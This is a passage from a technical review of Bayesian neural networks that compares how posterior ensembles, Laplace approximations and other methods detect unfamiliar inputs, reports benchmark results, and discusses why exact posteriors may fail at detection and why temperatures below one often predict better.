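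| Method | Near: AUROC | Near: FPR95 | Far: AUROC | Far: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.880 | 66% | 0.933 | 38% |
| ReAct with energy | 0.886 | 54% | 0.925 | 30% |
| SCOD | 0.897 | 39% | 0.926 | 21% |
| Laplace, last layer | 0.890 | 54% | 0.930 | 28% |
| SWAG | 0.900 | 45% | 0.942 | 22% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.911 | 40% | 0.946 | 19% |
| Perturb and Correct | 0.916 | 33% | 0.951 | 18% |

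SWAG and the last-layer Laplace approximation both approximate a posterior around one trained network. SWAG did better of the two, but the deep ensemble did better than both on all four measures. The Laplace approximation performed about the same as ReAct, which needs only one network. SCOD also uses a single network, and it missed about as many near inputs as the deep ensemble, but its AUROC was lower. Near inputs were harder for every method, and even Perturb and Correct wrongly accepted a third of them at the FPR95 threshold.

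The deep ensemble had the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10, 96.6% compared with 95.6% for Perturb and Correct, but it took much longer to train. Training one network took 8,010 seconds, so training five takes about eleven hours. Starting from a single trained network, SWAG took 56 more seconds, the Laplace approximation 16, and Perturb and Correct at most about 100. With 50 networks, each of these ensembles takes about 7.5 milliseconds to make a prediction for one image. The deep ensemble in the table had only five networks, so its predictions take far less computation.

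On ImageNet, the best detector was a single network. Quint used a vision transformer with 86.6 million parameters and again separated near collections, which contain similar but unknown objects, from far ones.

| Method | Near: AUROC | Far: AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.735 | 0.860 |
| Laplace, last layer | 0.730 | 0.874 |
| SCOD (restricted version) | 0.752 | 0.885 |
| Perturb and Correct | 0.765 | 0.879 |
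| Mahalanobis | 0.788 | 0.926 |

The Laplace approximation was slightly worse than plain confidence at detecting near inputs and slightly better at detecting far ones. Perturb and Correct reduced the ECE from 0.091 to 0.054. The Mahalanobis detector was clearly better at detection, although it leaves the network's probabilities, and therefore its calibration, unchanged.

Quint traced part of this difference to the network's internal features. Some combinations of features vary a lot among familiar images and others hardly at all. The Mahalanobis detector's near AUROC rose to 0.818 when it used only the 96 least variable combinations, and was 0.683 when it used only the 96 most variable ones. In the Perturb and Correct ensemble, however, 27% of the variation between networks was in the most variable combinations and only 5% in the least variable ones. An unfamiliar image can therefore be unusual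 in ways that cause little disagreement between the networks. This finding concerns one kind of ensemble, but the same could happen with posterior samples, since nothing in the free energy directs disagreement towards the features that best reveal unfamiliar inputs.

### Brain signals

Photographs have little label noise, so low confidence is a fairly reliable sign that a photograph is unfamiliar. Electrical recordings of brain activity are much noisier. In *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*, Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (2026) study brain-computer interfaces that recognise which movement a person is imagining. If the person imagines a movement that was not in the training data, the interface should do nothing.

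Mulder and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each person on three of four movement classes and used the fourth as the OOD class, leaving out each class in turn. Two of the seven detectors were Bayesian in a broad sense: Monte Carlo dropout with 50 passes and deep ensembles of five networks, both scored by predictive entropy. Mulder and colleagues do not give a temperature for either. The table shows the median AUROC on three datasets for these two detectors and three of the single-network ones.

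| Dataset | Dropout | Deep ensemble | Softmax | Energy | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNCI2014 (9 people) | 0.597 | 0.542 | 0.547 | 0.530 | 0.547 |
| Schirrmeister2017 (12 people) | 0.737 | 0.580 | 0.545 | 0.543 | 0.528 |
| Stieger2021 (62 people) | 0.679 | 0.686 | 0.665 | 0.673 | 0.625 |

Most of these values are not far above 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Dropout outperformed every other method in a statistical comparison across the datasets, but on the largest dataset its advantage over ordinary softmax scores was only 0.014. The remaining two detectors, which model the network's internal features explicitly, scored close to 0.5 or below it.

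Mulder and colleagues attribute the poor results to noise in familiar recordings, which can make a classifier more uncertain about known movements than about unknown ones. Detection was better for people whose familiar movements were easy to classify, and on the largest dataset the rank correlation between classification and detection performance was 0.83 for dropout. But good classification did not guarantee good detection. In the Schirrmeister2017 data, where people actually performed the movements, the AUROC was 0.96 for classifying known movements but only 0.58 for the deep ensemble's detection of unknown ones.

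### Low-rank adaptation of language models

Computing a posterior over all the weights of a large language model takes too much computation for most purposes, so researchers keep the original weights fixed and learn a distribution over a small addition to them, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a layer with weight matrix W₀, LoRA learns two thin matrices A and B and uses W₀ + BA in place of W₀. If the layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W₀ contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, A and B together contain 65,536.

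*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of making these additions Bayesian. One, BLoB, applies Bayes by Backprop to A. The paper describes its objective as the ELBO, so β = 1. Another, training-free Bayesianization, adds Gaussian noise to an already trained addition. It searches for the largest noise level that keeps performance on familiar data within a chosen tolerance, so the width of the distribution depends on this tolerance and not on a temperature.

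Earlier studies mostly used models with seven or eight billion parameters. Samplawski and colleagues tested text models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and text-and-image models with 2 to 8 billion. Each experiment ran on a single graphics card, usually with 48 GB of memory and sometimes with 80 GB. The sampling methods average ten predictions, so each answer takes about ten times as much computation as an ordinary one.

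This extra computation does not always bring a clear benefit. Samplawski and colleagues found that softmax temperature scaling, which needs only one network, was often competitive on the question sets that earlier studies used to measure calibration. On many of these sets, the model learns little from fine-tuning. For example, accuracy on the science questions of ARC-Challenge rose only from 91.2% to 91.8%. On Winogrande, a test of everyday reasoning, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 51% to 76%, but the NLL also rose, from 1.66 to 2.61, a sign of overconfidence. A Bayesian method has more overconfidence to correct there, although the differences between methods shrank as the training set grew.

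Tests under distribution shift often don't measure detection. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) adapted a model to OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tested it on other subjects. Its accuracy was 81.6% on OpenBookQA and 37.5% on engineering questions, while its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.057 to 0.204. An ordinary adaptation was less accurate on OpenBookQA, at 77.7%, but more accurate on engineering, at 41.2%. These figures measure accuracy and calibration, whereas a detection test would measure whether the model's uncertainty separates the engineering questions from the science questions.

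Quint ran such a detection test on text, with a much smaller model and without LoRA. Quint trained DistilBERT, a language model with 67 million parameters, to sort customers' banking questions into 77 categories, then tested it on questions that fit none of them. On the near questions, the energy score of the single network had an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.917 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.907 for Perturb and Correct. Although dropout detected these questions less well than the single network, it had the best calibration, with an ECE of 0.013 compared with 0.032 for the single network.

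### Weaknesses of the comparisons

Many of the differences between methods are small compared with the variation between training runs. On the far collections for CIFAR-10, Perturb and Correct led the deep ensemble by 0.005 in AUROC, which is no more than its own standard deviation over three runs. Kim and colleagues found an improvement of 0.042 on SVHN over four runs, but this is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so chance could explain it. Their improvement on LSUN is more convincing, at about 2.5 standard errors. Millard and colleagues report standard deviations but not the number of runs.

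Results can also depend on how the runs are organised. Quint trained networks to predict the motion of simulated robots and treated data from random actions as unfamiliar. For a humanoid robot, Perturb and Correct had an AUROC of 0.837 in a comparison over ten runs. In a separate study over 27 runs with a different protocol, its AUROC was 0.343, which is worse than guessing.

Tests show little difference between methods when the two datasets are easy to tell apart. House numbers look so different from CIFAR-10 photographs that the single network of Millard and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.953, and the best method improved on it by only 0.02. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding improvement was 0.06. Difficulty also varies between classes within a dataset. In the brain recordings of Stieger2021, Mulder and colleagues found that resting was easier to detect as an unknown class than moving either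 hand. Testing a detector only on resting would therefore overstate how well it detects unknown classes.

The choice of score can affect results more than the choice of ensemble. In Raina and Schmah's CIFAR-10 experiment, changing the score for the same Bayesian network made a much larger difference than changing the method did in most of this section's comparisons. A researcher who tries several scores and reports only the best can make almost any ensemble look strong. The studies in this section use different scores, so their AUROC values are not directly comparable.

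Looking at the OOD results before fixing the other settings has a similar effect. On ImageNet, Quint chose the amount of noise using only familiar images, allowing accuracy to fall by at most half a percentage point. But Quint developed this rule after an initial study that had already examined OOD behaviour at several noise levels, so it does not present the result as a preregistered test.

Choosing settings only by performance on familiar data avoids this problem but may not give the best detector. In the same ImageNet experiment, the near AUROC was 0.756 when Quint allowed accuracy to fall by a quarter of a point, 0.765 with half a point and 0.773 with a full point. A developer who tuned the ensemble for accuracy alone would have chosen less noise and detected fewer unfamiliar images. Such tuning can also favour some methods over others, because methods differ in how much accuracy they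 lose as their networks become more varied.

The same concern applies to the temperature. Millard and colleagues and Kim and colleagues each tried more than one temperature when measuring classification and calibration, but ran their detection tests at only one. With T = 1 instead of 45,000, for example, the sequential Monte Carlo ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.2% to 88.6% and its ECE rose from 0.050 to 0.070. The temperature that gave better predictions may not have been the better one for detection.

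## Would the exact posterior detect unfamiliar inputs?

Every posterior ensemble in these tests was an approximation, so a poor result could be blamed on the approximation. D'Angelo and Henning ask whether the exact posterior would do better. Papers on new approximation methods often include an OOD test, which gives the impression that the exact posterior is a good detector. If nobody knows how well the exact posterior detects unfamiliar inputs, a high AUROC is no evidence that an approximation is close to it.

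### The argument

The argument has four steps:

1. The training loss measures predictions only where training data lie. It says nothing directly about predictions elsewhere.
2. Detection by disagreement requires that the networks with high posterior probability agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones.
3. Bayes' rule only reweights networks by how well they fit the training data. Whether the remaining networks disagree elsewhere depends on which functions the prior made probable.
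4. For a neural network, the architecture and the prior over weights together determine this prior over functions. People rarely choose either with unfamiliar inputs in mind.

A thought experiment shows how the second step can fail. Suppose only two hypotheses exist, g and h, which give different predictions for every possible input, and the data come from g. If g gives each training label a probability of 0.9 and h gives it 0.1, ten examples make g about 3.5 billion times as probable as h. The posterior then puts almost all its weight on g, so there is practically no disagreement about any input, including an airplane, even though the data contained no airplanes. A temperature of β = 10 would reduce the ratio to 9 and restore the disagreement, but it would do so on familiar inputs as well, because g and h also differ there.

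Neural networks can represent far more than two functions, and many of these fit the training data but differ elsewhere. D'Angelo and Henning accept this but doubt that flexibility is enough for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because the posterior also depends on the prior probability of each function.

### Exact inference with Gaussian processes

To test this without approximation error, they used Gaussian processes, the distributions over functions that networks approach as they become infinitely wide. The values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and a kernel k(x, x') gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. With a suitable prior over the weights, the network's architecture determines the kernel. For regression with Gaussian noise, the posterior then has an exact formula. Its variance at a new input x* is

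variance(x*) = k(x*, x*) − Σ_i b_i(x*) k(x*, x_i)

The first term is the prior variance, and the sum is how much the training inputs x_i reduce it. The coefficients b_i follow from the kernel and the noise variance.

A popular choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−‖x − x'‖²/(2l²)), where l is a length scale. Its prior variance is the same everywhere, and each training input reduces the variance only nearby. The posterior variance is therefore roughly a constant minus an estimate of the density of the training inputs, which makes it suitable for detecting OOD inputs if OOD means improbable under p(x).

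Other priors behave differently. The table compares an RBF kernel with l = 1 and a prior over straight lines y = a + bx, where a and b each have variance 1. Both are conditioned on one observation at x = −2 and one at x = 2, with a noise variance of 0.02.

| Input | Posterior variance, RBF kernel | Posterior variance, straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| x = 2, a training input | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| x = 0, in the gap | 0.96 | 0.01 |
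| x = 10, far outside | 1.00 | 0.26 |

With straight lines, the variance in the gap is half that at the training inputs, because the observations on either side both constrain the middle of the line. A detector based on this posterior would rank the gap as more familiar than the training data.

Straight lines are an extreme case, but common networks can come close. Most use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) drew random ReLU networks and found them nearly linear over the whole range of a one-dimensional test problem.

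D'Angelo and Henning compared kernels on small two-dimensional data sets. In one, 50 training points lay on two concentric rings, so the centre and the space between the rings were unfamiliar. The RBF kernel gave high uncertainty in both places, but the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network did not. The prior variance of the ReLU kernel depends on the length of the input, and its covariances do not follow the distance between inputs, so the comparison with a density estimate no longer holds. Networks with a cosine activation have a kernel close to the RBF kernel and gave similarly useful uncertainty. The weakness is therefore specific to some architectures.

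They then sampled finite networks with HMC, using five chains of 5,000 steps. Even at moderate widths, the uncertainty resembled that of the corresponding infinite network. The uncertainty also depended on the weight prior. In one regression problem, they gave the same network two priors, one of which reduced the weight variance as the layers widened. Both versions fitted the data well, but their uncertainty differed greatly away from the data.

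The results on images are less clear. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes on 1,000 images to separate two MNIST digits, and treated the other eight digits and pictures of clothing as OOD. The table gives averages over five pairs of digits.

| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, l = 1 | 99.4% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, l = 5 | 99.5% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
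| RBF, l = 10 | 99.4% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.9% | 0.884 | 0.995 |

The RBF kernel, which looked ideal in two dimensions, was no better than the ReLU kernel here. It relies on the distance between pixel values, and some unfamiliar images were closer to the training images than some familiar test images were, so no length scale could separate them all. The exact posterior of the ReLU network detected clothing almost perfectly. The experiments show that exact inference doesn't guarantee detection, but they don't show that it usually fails on images. D'Angelo and Henning also searched two-dimensional slices of the image space for the points where the ReLU posterior was most certain. The images they found hardly looked like digits, a weakness that the good AUROC doesn't show.

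### A trade-off with generalisation

D'Angelo and Henning also argue that good predictions and high uncertainty on OOD inputs can require different priors. They fitted 35 noisy points from a sine wave, once with an RBF kernel and once with a kernel that allows only periodic functions. The periodic kernel had a lower squared error on test data (0.014 versus 0.029, with overlapping margins of error) and a clearly higher log evidence (−23.5 versus −27.6). But a periodic function repeats outside the range of the training data, so the posterior was confident there too, and its uncertainty no longer showed where the data were.

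At β = 1, the lowest possible free energy is minus the log evidence, which is 23.5 for the periodic prior and 27.6 for the RBF prior. Choosing the periodic prior for its lower free energy would give the worse detector.

Whether this is a failure depends on the detector's purpose. If the process really is periodic, the confident predictions outside the training range are correct, and a user who only wants to avoid wrong answers can safely accept them. The trade-off matters for users who want to know when an input differs from the training data, whether or not the prediction is right.

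### Inputs that never vary in training

Uncertainty can also persist where it does harm. In MNIST, many pixels near the border are black, with value zero, in every training image, so the first-layer weights attached to them cannot affect the training loss. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) proves that the exact posterior of such a weight is its prior, provided that the prior treats it as independent of the other weights. The MAP solution sets the weight to zero instead.

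The difference appears when a test image has noise near the border. Suppose 100 pixels there take the value 0.5 and their weights have a prior standard deviation of 0.1. Each hidden unit in a sampled network then receives an additional random input with a standard deviation of 0.1 × 0.5 × √100 = 0.5, while the hidden units in the MAP network receive no additional input.

Izmailov and colleagues extend the proof to any linear relation that holds throughout the training data. If two pixels are always equal, for example, the difference between their weights keeps its prior distribution. Convolutional networks, which apply one small filter across the image, have the same problem when the relation holds in every patch the filter covers.

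In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 ensemble sampled with HMC was over five percentage points more accurate than a MAP network on ordinary test images, but on strongly pixelated images its accuracy was 44% and the MAP network's was 69%. Noise was especially damaging, as the theory predicts, because it breaks linear relations between pixels. Rotating or shifting an image mostly preserves these relations, and did less damage. Deep ensembles, SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout largely avoid the problem because they stay close to MAP solutions, so their robustness is not evidence that the exact posterior is robust.

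Lowering T should help because, unlike lowering β, it narrows the spread of unconstrained weights. On MNIST, Izmailov and colleagues found that T = 0.01 improved accuracy under some kinds of noise, reduced it on brightened and striped images, and gave no significant improvement on average. On CIFAR-10, the overall gain was marginal.

These experiments measured accuracy rather than detection. The same random weights may be useful for detection, because they make the sampled networks disagree when border pixels light up, much as the unconstrained weight θ₂ did in the earlier regression example. If the noisy image still shows a recognisable digit, though, a user may prefer a correct answer to an alarm. An unfamiliar image with a black border doesn't activate these weights, so they don't help detect it.

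Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that gives the first-layer weights a covariance of αS + εI, where S is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, α sets the scale and ε is a small constant. The weights then barely vary in directions where the inputs never vary. This prior improved accuracy on most corrupted images, although the Bayesian ensemble remained worse than the MAP network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast. The prior should also remove the disagreement that could reveal border noise, another case of the trade-off between generalisation and detection.

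### Far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that a single ReLU network becomes overconfident far from the data, with its confidence approaching one as almost any input is multiplied by an ever larger number δ. The network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each. The scaled input eventually enters a region that extends to infinity, where the logits grow in proportion to δ.

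Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, show that a Gaussian distribution over the weights prevents this in classifiers with two classes. If the logit has mean m and variance v across the sampled networks, the averaged probability is approximately

p ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−m / √(1 + πv/8)))

Far from the data, m grows with δ and v with δ², so the ratio in the exponent approaches a constant. For m = 3δ and v = δ², the confidence approaches 0.992 instead of one. With ten times the variance, which is what T = 10 gives for a Gaussian posterior over the last layer, it approaches 0.82. The proof needs random weights only in the last layer, and it holds for any Gaussian with positive variance in every direction, even one that doesn't resemble the posterior. It therefore supports adding weight uncertainty, but not exact Bayesian inference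 in particular.

They tested a Laplace approximation of the last layer on classifiers with ten classes. The table gives the AUROC for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The noise images had pixel values multiplied by 2,000, far beyond the range of real images.

| OOD collection | Single network | Last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.958 | 0.964 |
| LSUN | 0.919 | 0.927 |
| Scaled noise | 0.109 | 1.000 |

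The improvement on real photographs was less than 0.01. The noise result is also less impressive than it looks, because Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior variance using unscaled noise images as examples of OOD inputs. On MNIST, the last-layer method had an AUROC of only 0.096 on scaled noise, while a Laplace approximation that covered all layers and included correlations between weights had an AUROC of 0.973.

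A confidence limit of 0.992 is still overconfident. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig trace this to the variance, which grows only with the square of the distance from the data. They add a Gaussian process whose variance grows with the cube of the distance, so that all classes become equally probable as the distance goes to infinity. The addition is negligible near the data and leaves the mean of the logits almost unchanged, so one can apply it to an already trained network. This result does not guarantee low confidence in a gap between groups of training data, or for an unfamiliar photograph whose pixel values lie in the usual range.

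### Priors on functions

If the prior over functions determines how the networks behave on unfamiliar inputs, one remedy is to choose that prior directly. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this is hard to do through the weights because they have no interpretation of their own, and instead learns the prior from related tasks.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested the effect of the prior with an ensemble. Each member contains a fixed random function and a trainable network that learns to cancel it at the training inputs. Where the cancellation fails, the members disagree. The fixed functions were either random ReLU networks or approximate draws from a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel. On eight tables of measurements, the researchers removed the middle third of the data along one variable and treated the removed points as OOD, keeping only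 those with unusually large prediction errors. The average AUROC was 0.844 with the Gaussian process functions, 0.749 with the ReLU networks and 0.734 for an ordinary ensemble whose members weighted the training examples differently.

This agrees with the Gaussian-process analysis, though only for data with few variables. The AUROC of 0.844 came from the best length scale that Diaz-Bone and colleagues tried, and doubling the length scale reduced it to 0.802. Although the RBF-like functions improved detection, their uncertainty was worse at ranking prediction errors, with a correlation of 0.18 compared with 0.30 for the ordinary ensemble. The experiment isolates the effect of the prior function, but it doesn't show what full Bayesian inference would do with that prior, because these ensembles are not samples from an exact posterior.

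*Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) recounts an earlier proof that the KL divergence from a neural network's distribution over functions to a Gaussian-process prior is generally infinite, because the two distributions put all their probability on sets of functions that do not overlap. The complexity term in the free energy is then infinite for every network distribution, at any positive β. One solution is to give the prior the same architecture as the posterior and treat the network as approximately linear in its weights, which makes the divergence computable.

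Other methods avoid this divergence. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025) adjusts the activation functions and the weight prior until a wide network behaves like a chosen Gaussian process. The software library *laplax* (2025) offers a version of the Laplace approximation with a Gaussian-process prior, which is useful when the user knows, for example, that a signal is periodic. The sine-wave experiment showed that such knowledge can improve predictions while making detection worse.

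D'Angelo and Henning have another objection to methods that transfer a chosen function prior to a network. The user has to specify the inputs on which the network should match the prior, and the network may not match it on other inputs. Choosing a set that covers all unfamiliar inputs is nearly as difficult as collecting OOD examples for training.

*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) places the prior on the unknown distribution of the data instead of on the weights. The method samples a plausible data distribution, finds the best weights for it, and repeats this to build an ensemble of networks. The paper argues that this preserves uncertainty wherever no data have appeared, including the gaps where mean-field methods are often overconfident. The user must still supply a base distribution that describes where data could lie.

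### Repulsion between functions

Another remedy is to push the networks' predictions apart during training, as some of the repulsive-particle methods mentioned earlier do. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, study repulsion between weights and between functions. They show that training a repulsive ensemble reduces its KL divergence to the true posterior, whereas each member of an ordinary ensemble moves toward a MAP solution. According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), repulsion between predictions improved OOD detection over standard deep ensembles.

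This only partly answers the original question, because if repulsion brings an ensemble closer to the exact posterior, the ensemble also acquires whatever weaknesses that posterior has on unfamiliar inputs. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) reduces the computation by sharing most of the network and training several final layers to differ on a chosen set of inputs. Training the layers to differ on familiar images works against detection, which requires them to agree there. Using other images requires a guess about what unfamiliar inputs will look like.

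### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues reject the whole approach, arguing that a classifier's uncertainty concerns which known label is right, not whether the input comes from another distribution. Their experiment also supports their earlier point that disagreement shrinks as familiar data accumulate. They fitted a Bayesian last layer to the features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the posterior narrowed and detection got worse, approaching that of a single MAP network.

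The experiment kept the features fixed, which favours this outcome because it leaves out unconstrained weights, such as those attached to black pixels. D'Angelo and Henning likewise note that disagreement outside the range of the data may persist even with unlimited training data. Raina and Schmah found that Bayesian scores did well in experiments with at most 5,000 training images, where the objection is weakest.

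Fixed features also limit what any detector can find. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so the features of the two animals overlapped, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of only 0.537. A posterior over all layers could include networks whose features do separate cats from dogs, but whether those networks have much probability again depends on the prior.

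Another part of their argument applies even to the RBF kernel. A score that measures how improbable an input is under p(x) doesn't depend on where unfamiliar inputs occur. Suppose familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar ones a Gaussian with mean 2 and the same variance. Ranking inputs by their improbability under the familiar distribution is the same as ranking them by their distance from 0, and gives an AUROC of 0.86. Ranking them by x gives 0.92, because large negative values are almost certainly familiar. Knowing this requires information about the unfamiliar inputs, so even a perfect model of the training distribution need not be the best detector for a particular test. It can still be a reasonable choice when no such information exists, since an AUROC of 0.86 is well above the 0.5 expected from random ranking.

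### Inputs built to look familiar

An adversary may design an input to get past a detector. Arbel and colleagues list vulnerability to adversarial attacks among the problems that Bayesian neural networks are meant to address. Izmailov and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Carbone and colleagues that these networks resist gradient-based attacks in the limit of very large networks and unlimited data. They also cite work by Wicker and colleagues on training Bayesian neural networks with guaranteed robustness. Such results generally concern small changes to a familiar input that are meant to alter the answer. They do not guarantee that sampled networks will disagree about an unfamiliar input designed to make them agree. D'Angelo and Henning found regions of high confidence with images that hardly resembled digits, which suggests that such inputs can exist even under exact inference. Disagreement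 alone is therefore not a dependable defence against someone trying to avoid detection.

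## Why do temperatures below one often predict better?

The standard temperature, T = 1, is weak at detection and can also give poor predictions on familiar inputs. In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues reported that classifiers sampled at T = 1 predicted worse than the same classifiers sampled at much lower temperatures. They called this the cold posterior effect, and researchers still disagree about its cause.

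Their main experiment trained a ResNet-20 on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They gave every weight a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, augmented the images with random flips and crops, and averaged the predictions of 27 networks from a stochastic-gradient sampler. At T = 1, this ensemble classified 88.2% of the test images correctly, while a single network trained by stochastic gradient descent reached 92.2%. Accuracy and NLL improved clearly once T fell below 0.1, and at T = 10⁻⁴ the ensemble outperformed the single network. The ECE improved as well. For a second network, which classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, the best temperatures lay between about 0.01 and 0.2.

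Many researchers had already used low temperatures with little comment. Wenzel and colleagues found earlier papers with weights on the complexity term from 1/2 down to 10⁻⁵, and they knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at T = 1. The effect also occurs outside classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) tested five temperatures in Bayesian Q-learning, in which a program learns to estimate the value of each possible action. Average scores over 50 runs on simplified Atari games were higher at lower temperatures.

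### Why T = 1 should be best

Suppose the prior and the likelihood are correct, meaning that the true network is a random draw from the prior and produces labels as the likelihood assumes. Then, given the training data D, the label of a new input x has the distribution p(y | x, D), which is the Bayesian average at T = 1. A classifier that predicts another distribution r(y) has an expected NLL that is higher by KL(p ‖ r), which is never negative, so no other temperature can do better on average.

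In the earlier two-network example, the posterior was 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, and the averaged probability of "cat" was 0.76. At T = 0.1, the ratio of A's posterior probability to B's rises from 3 to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, so the prediction is practically the same as A's, 0.98. If the model is correct, the image shows a cat with probability 0.76, and the expected NLL is 0.55 for the standard posterior and 0.95 for the cold one.

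The guarantee holds on average over data sets that the model could have generated. A temperature other than one can predict better on a particular data set by luck, but it should not do so consistently. If it does, something must be wrong with the sampling, the prior or the likelihood.

Wenzel and colleagues first tested whether poor sampling could explain why temperatures below one predict better. They generated labels from small networks drawn from the prior, so that T = 1 had to be best, and both their sampler and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) predicted best at that temperature. On CIFAR-10, the best temperature stayed below one for every batch size from 32 to 256. They also estimated that an infinitely large ensemble at T = 1 would lower the NLL only from 0.358 to 0.341, still worse than the cold ensembles. Poor sampling is therefore unlikely to explain their image result, although the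 comparison with HMC covered only networks with ten units per layer.

### Label noise in curated data

CIFAR-10 has unusually reliable labels because the people who assembled it discarded unclear pictures and checked the rest. A Bayesian network that assumes more label noise than there is will treat some correct labels as errors and fit them less closely than it should. Lowering the temperature makes it fit them more closely.

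Aitchison's statistical theory of cold posteriors derives a temperature from how the dataset was curated. Suppose H people label each picture independently, and the curators keep the picture only if all of them agree. If each person chooses label y with probability p(y | x), all H choose it with probability p(y | x)^H. The correct likelihood for the remaining pictures is therefore the ordinary likelihood raised to the power H, which gives the tempered posterior with β = 1/H.

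This also answers Wenzel and colleagues' objection that the tempered probabilities are not a valid likelihood because they do not add up to one. Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues reply in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* that, for temperatures below one, an additional outcome that never occurs in the data can account for the missing probability. In the earlier example, the class probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, and their squares add up to 0.82. The additional outcome is that the two labellers disagree and the curators discard the picture, which has the remaining probability of 0.18.

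Curation alone cannot plausibly explain the lowest temperatures, since β = 0.01 would require 100 independent labellers per picture and β = 10⁻⁴ would require 10,000. But a network may overestimate label noise for other reasons. Adlam and colleagues calculated the model's probability that a second label for the same image would differ from the first. In a two-class Gaussian process with a logit variance of 1,000, this probability was 2% at T = 1 and 0.4% at T = 0.01. They then fitted a Gaussian process to 100 points whose noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. T = 1 gave the lowest NLL when they assumed the correct noise. The best temperature was below one when they assumed a standard deviation of 1, and above one when they assumed 0.01.

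In that regression problem, T does not affect the average prediction, so cooling cannot make it more accurate. In classification, however, cooling can improve accuracy. Adlam and colleagues trained a Gaussian-process classifier on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the kernel of a very wide network, and found that temperatures below one improved both accuracy and log-likelihood. Their experiment sampled function values instead of network weights, so the difficulty of exploring weight space cannot explain the improvement.

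Kapoor and colleagues calculate how little an ordinary classifier may learn from one label. Suppose every combination of probabilities for C classes is equally plausible before seeing the label. One observed label then raises the expected probability of its class to 2/(C + 1). With 100 classes, this is only 2%, even for a training image whose label is certain. Tempering counts the label 1/β times, so the expected probability becomes (1 + 1/β)/(C + 1/β), or 50.5% at β = 0.01. The real prior over weights does not make all combinations equally plausible, so the actual confidence may be quite different.

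Kapoor and colleagues get a similar effect at T = 1 with a noisy Dirichlet model, which keeps the ordinary likelihood but adds a prior that favors confident predictions on every training image, whichever class is predicted. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the ordinary classifier was most accurate at T = 10⁻³, while the accuracy of the noisy Dirichlet model hardly depended on the temperature and was close to the best at T = 1. When they corrupted some of the labels, the best temperature changed with the amount of corruption, as we would expect from the explanation.

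The strongest evidence against label noise as a complete explanation is that turning off data augmentation removed the effect in some experiments on CIFAR-10, even though the labels were just as carefully curated. Pitas and Arbel object on different grounds. They trained ten networks per data set with similar training and test errors and fitted a Laplace approximation around each one. For some values of β, the ten approximations had widely different test errors, even though they shared the same β, data, likelihood and prior variance. The assumed label noise was also the same for all ten, so the temperature cannot only be correcting it. The approximation matters too, although the assumed noise may still have been wrong.

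### Data augmentation

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, sampled realistic networks with HMC, computing every gradient on the full training set. They used 512 specialised processors, and the CIFAR-10 run took more computation than 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. Without data augmentation, an ensemble of 720 ResNet-20 networks sampled at T = 1 had higher accuracy and a lower NLL than a single trained network or a deep ensemble of 50.

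Izmailov and colleagues used the film reviews instead of CIFAR-10 to find the best temperature with HMC. Among six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and NLL, while colder posteriors had a slightly better ECE. This contradicts the text result of Wenzel and colleagues, which probably depended on the settings of the sampler. Their paper reported an accuracy of about 81% at T = 1, but their code reached 85.5% when Izmailov and colleagues ran it with its default settings.

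The effect on CIFAR-10 did reproduce with the same code. Izmailov and colleagues then switched data augmentation on and off, and replaced batch normalisation with filter response normalisation, which treats each image separately.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | NLL, T = 1 | NLL, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
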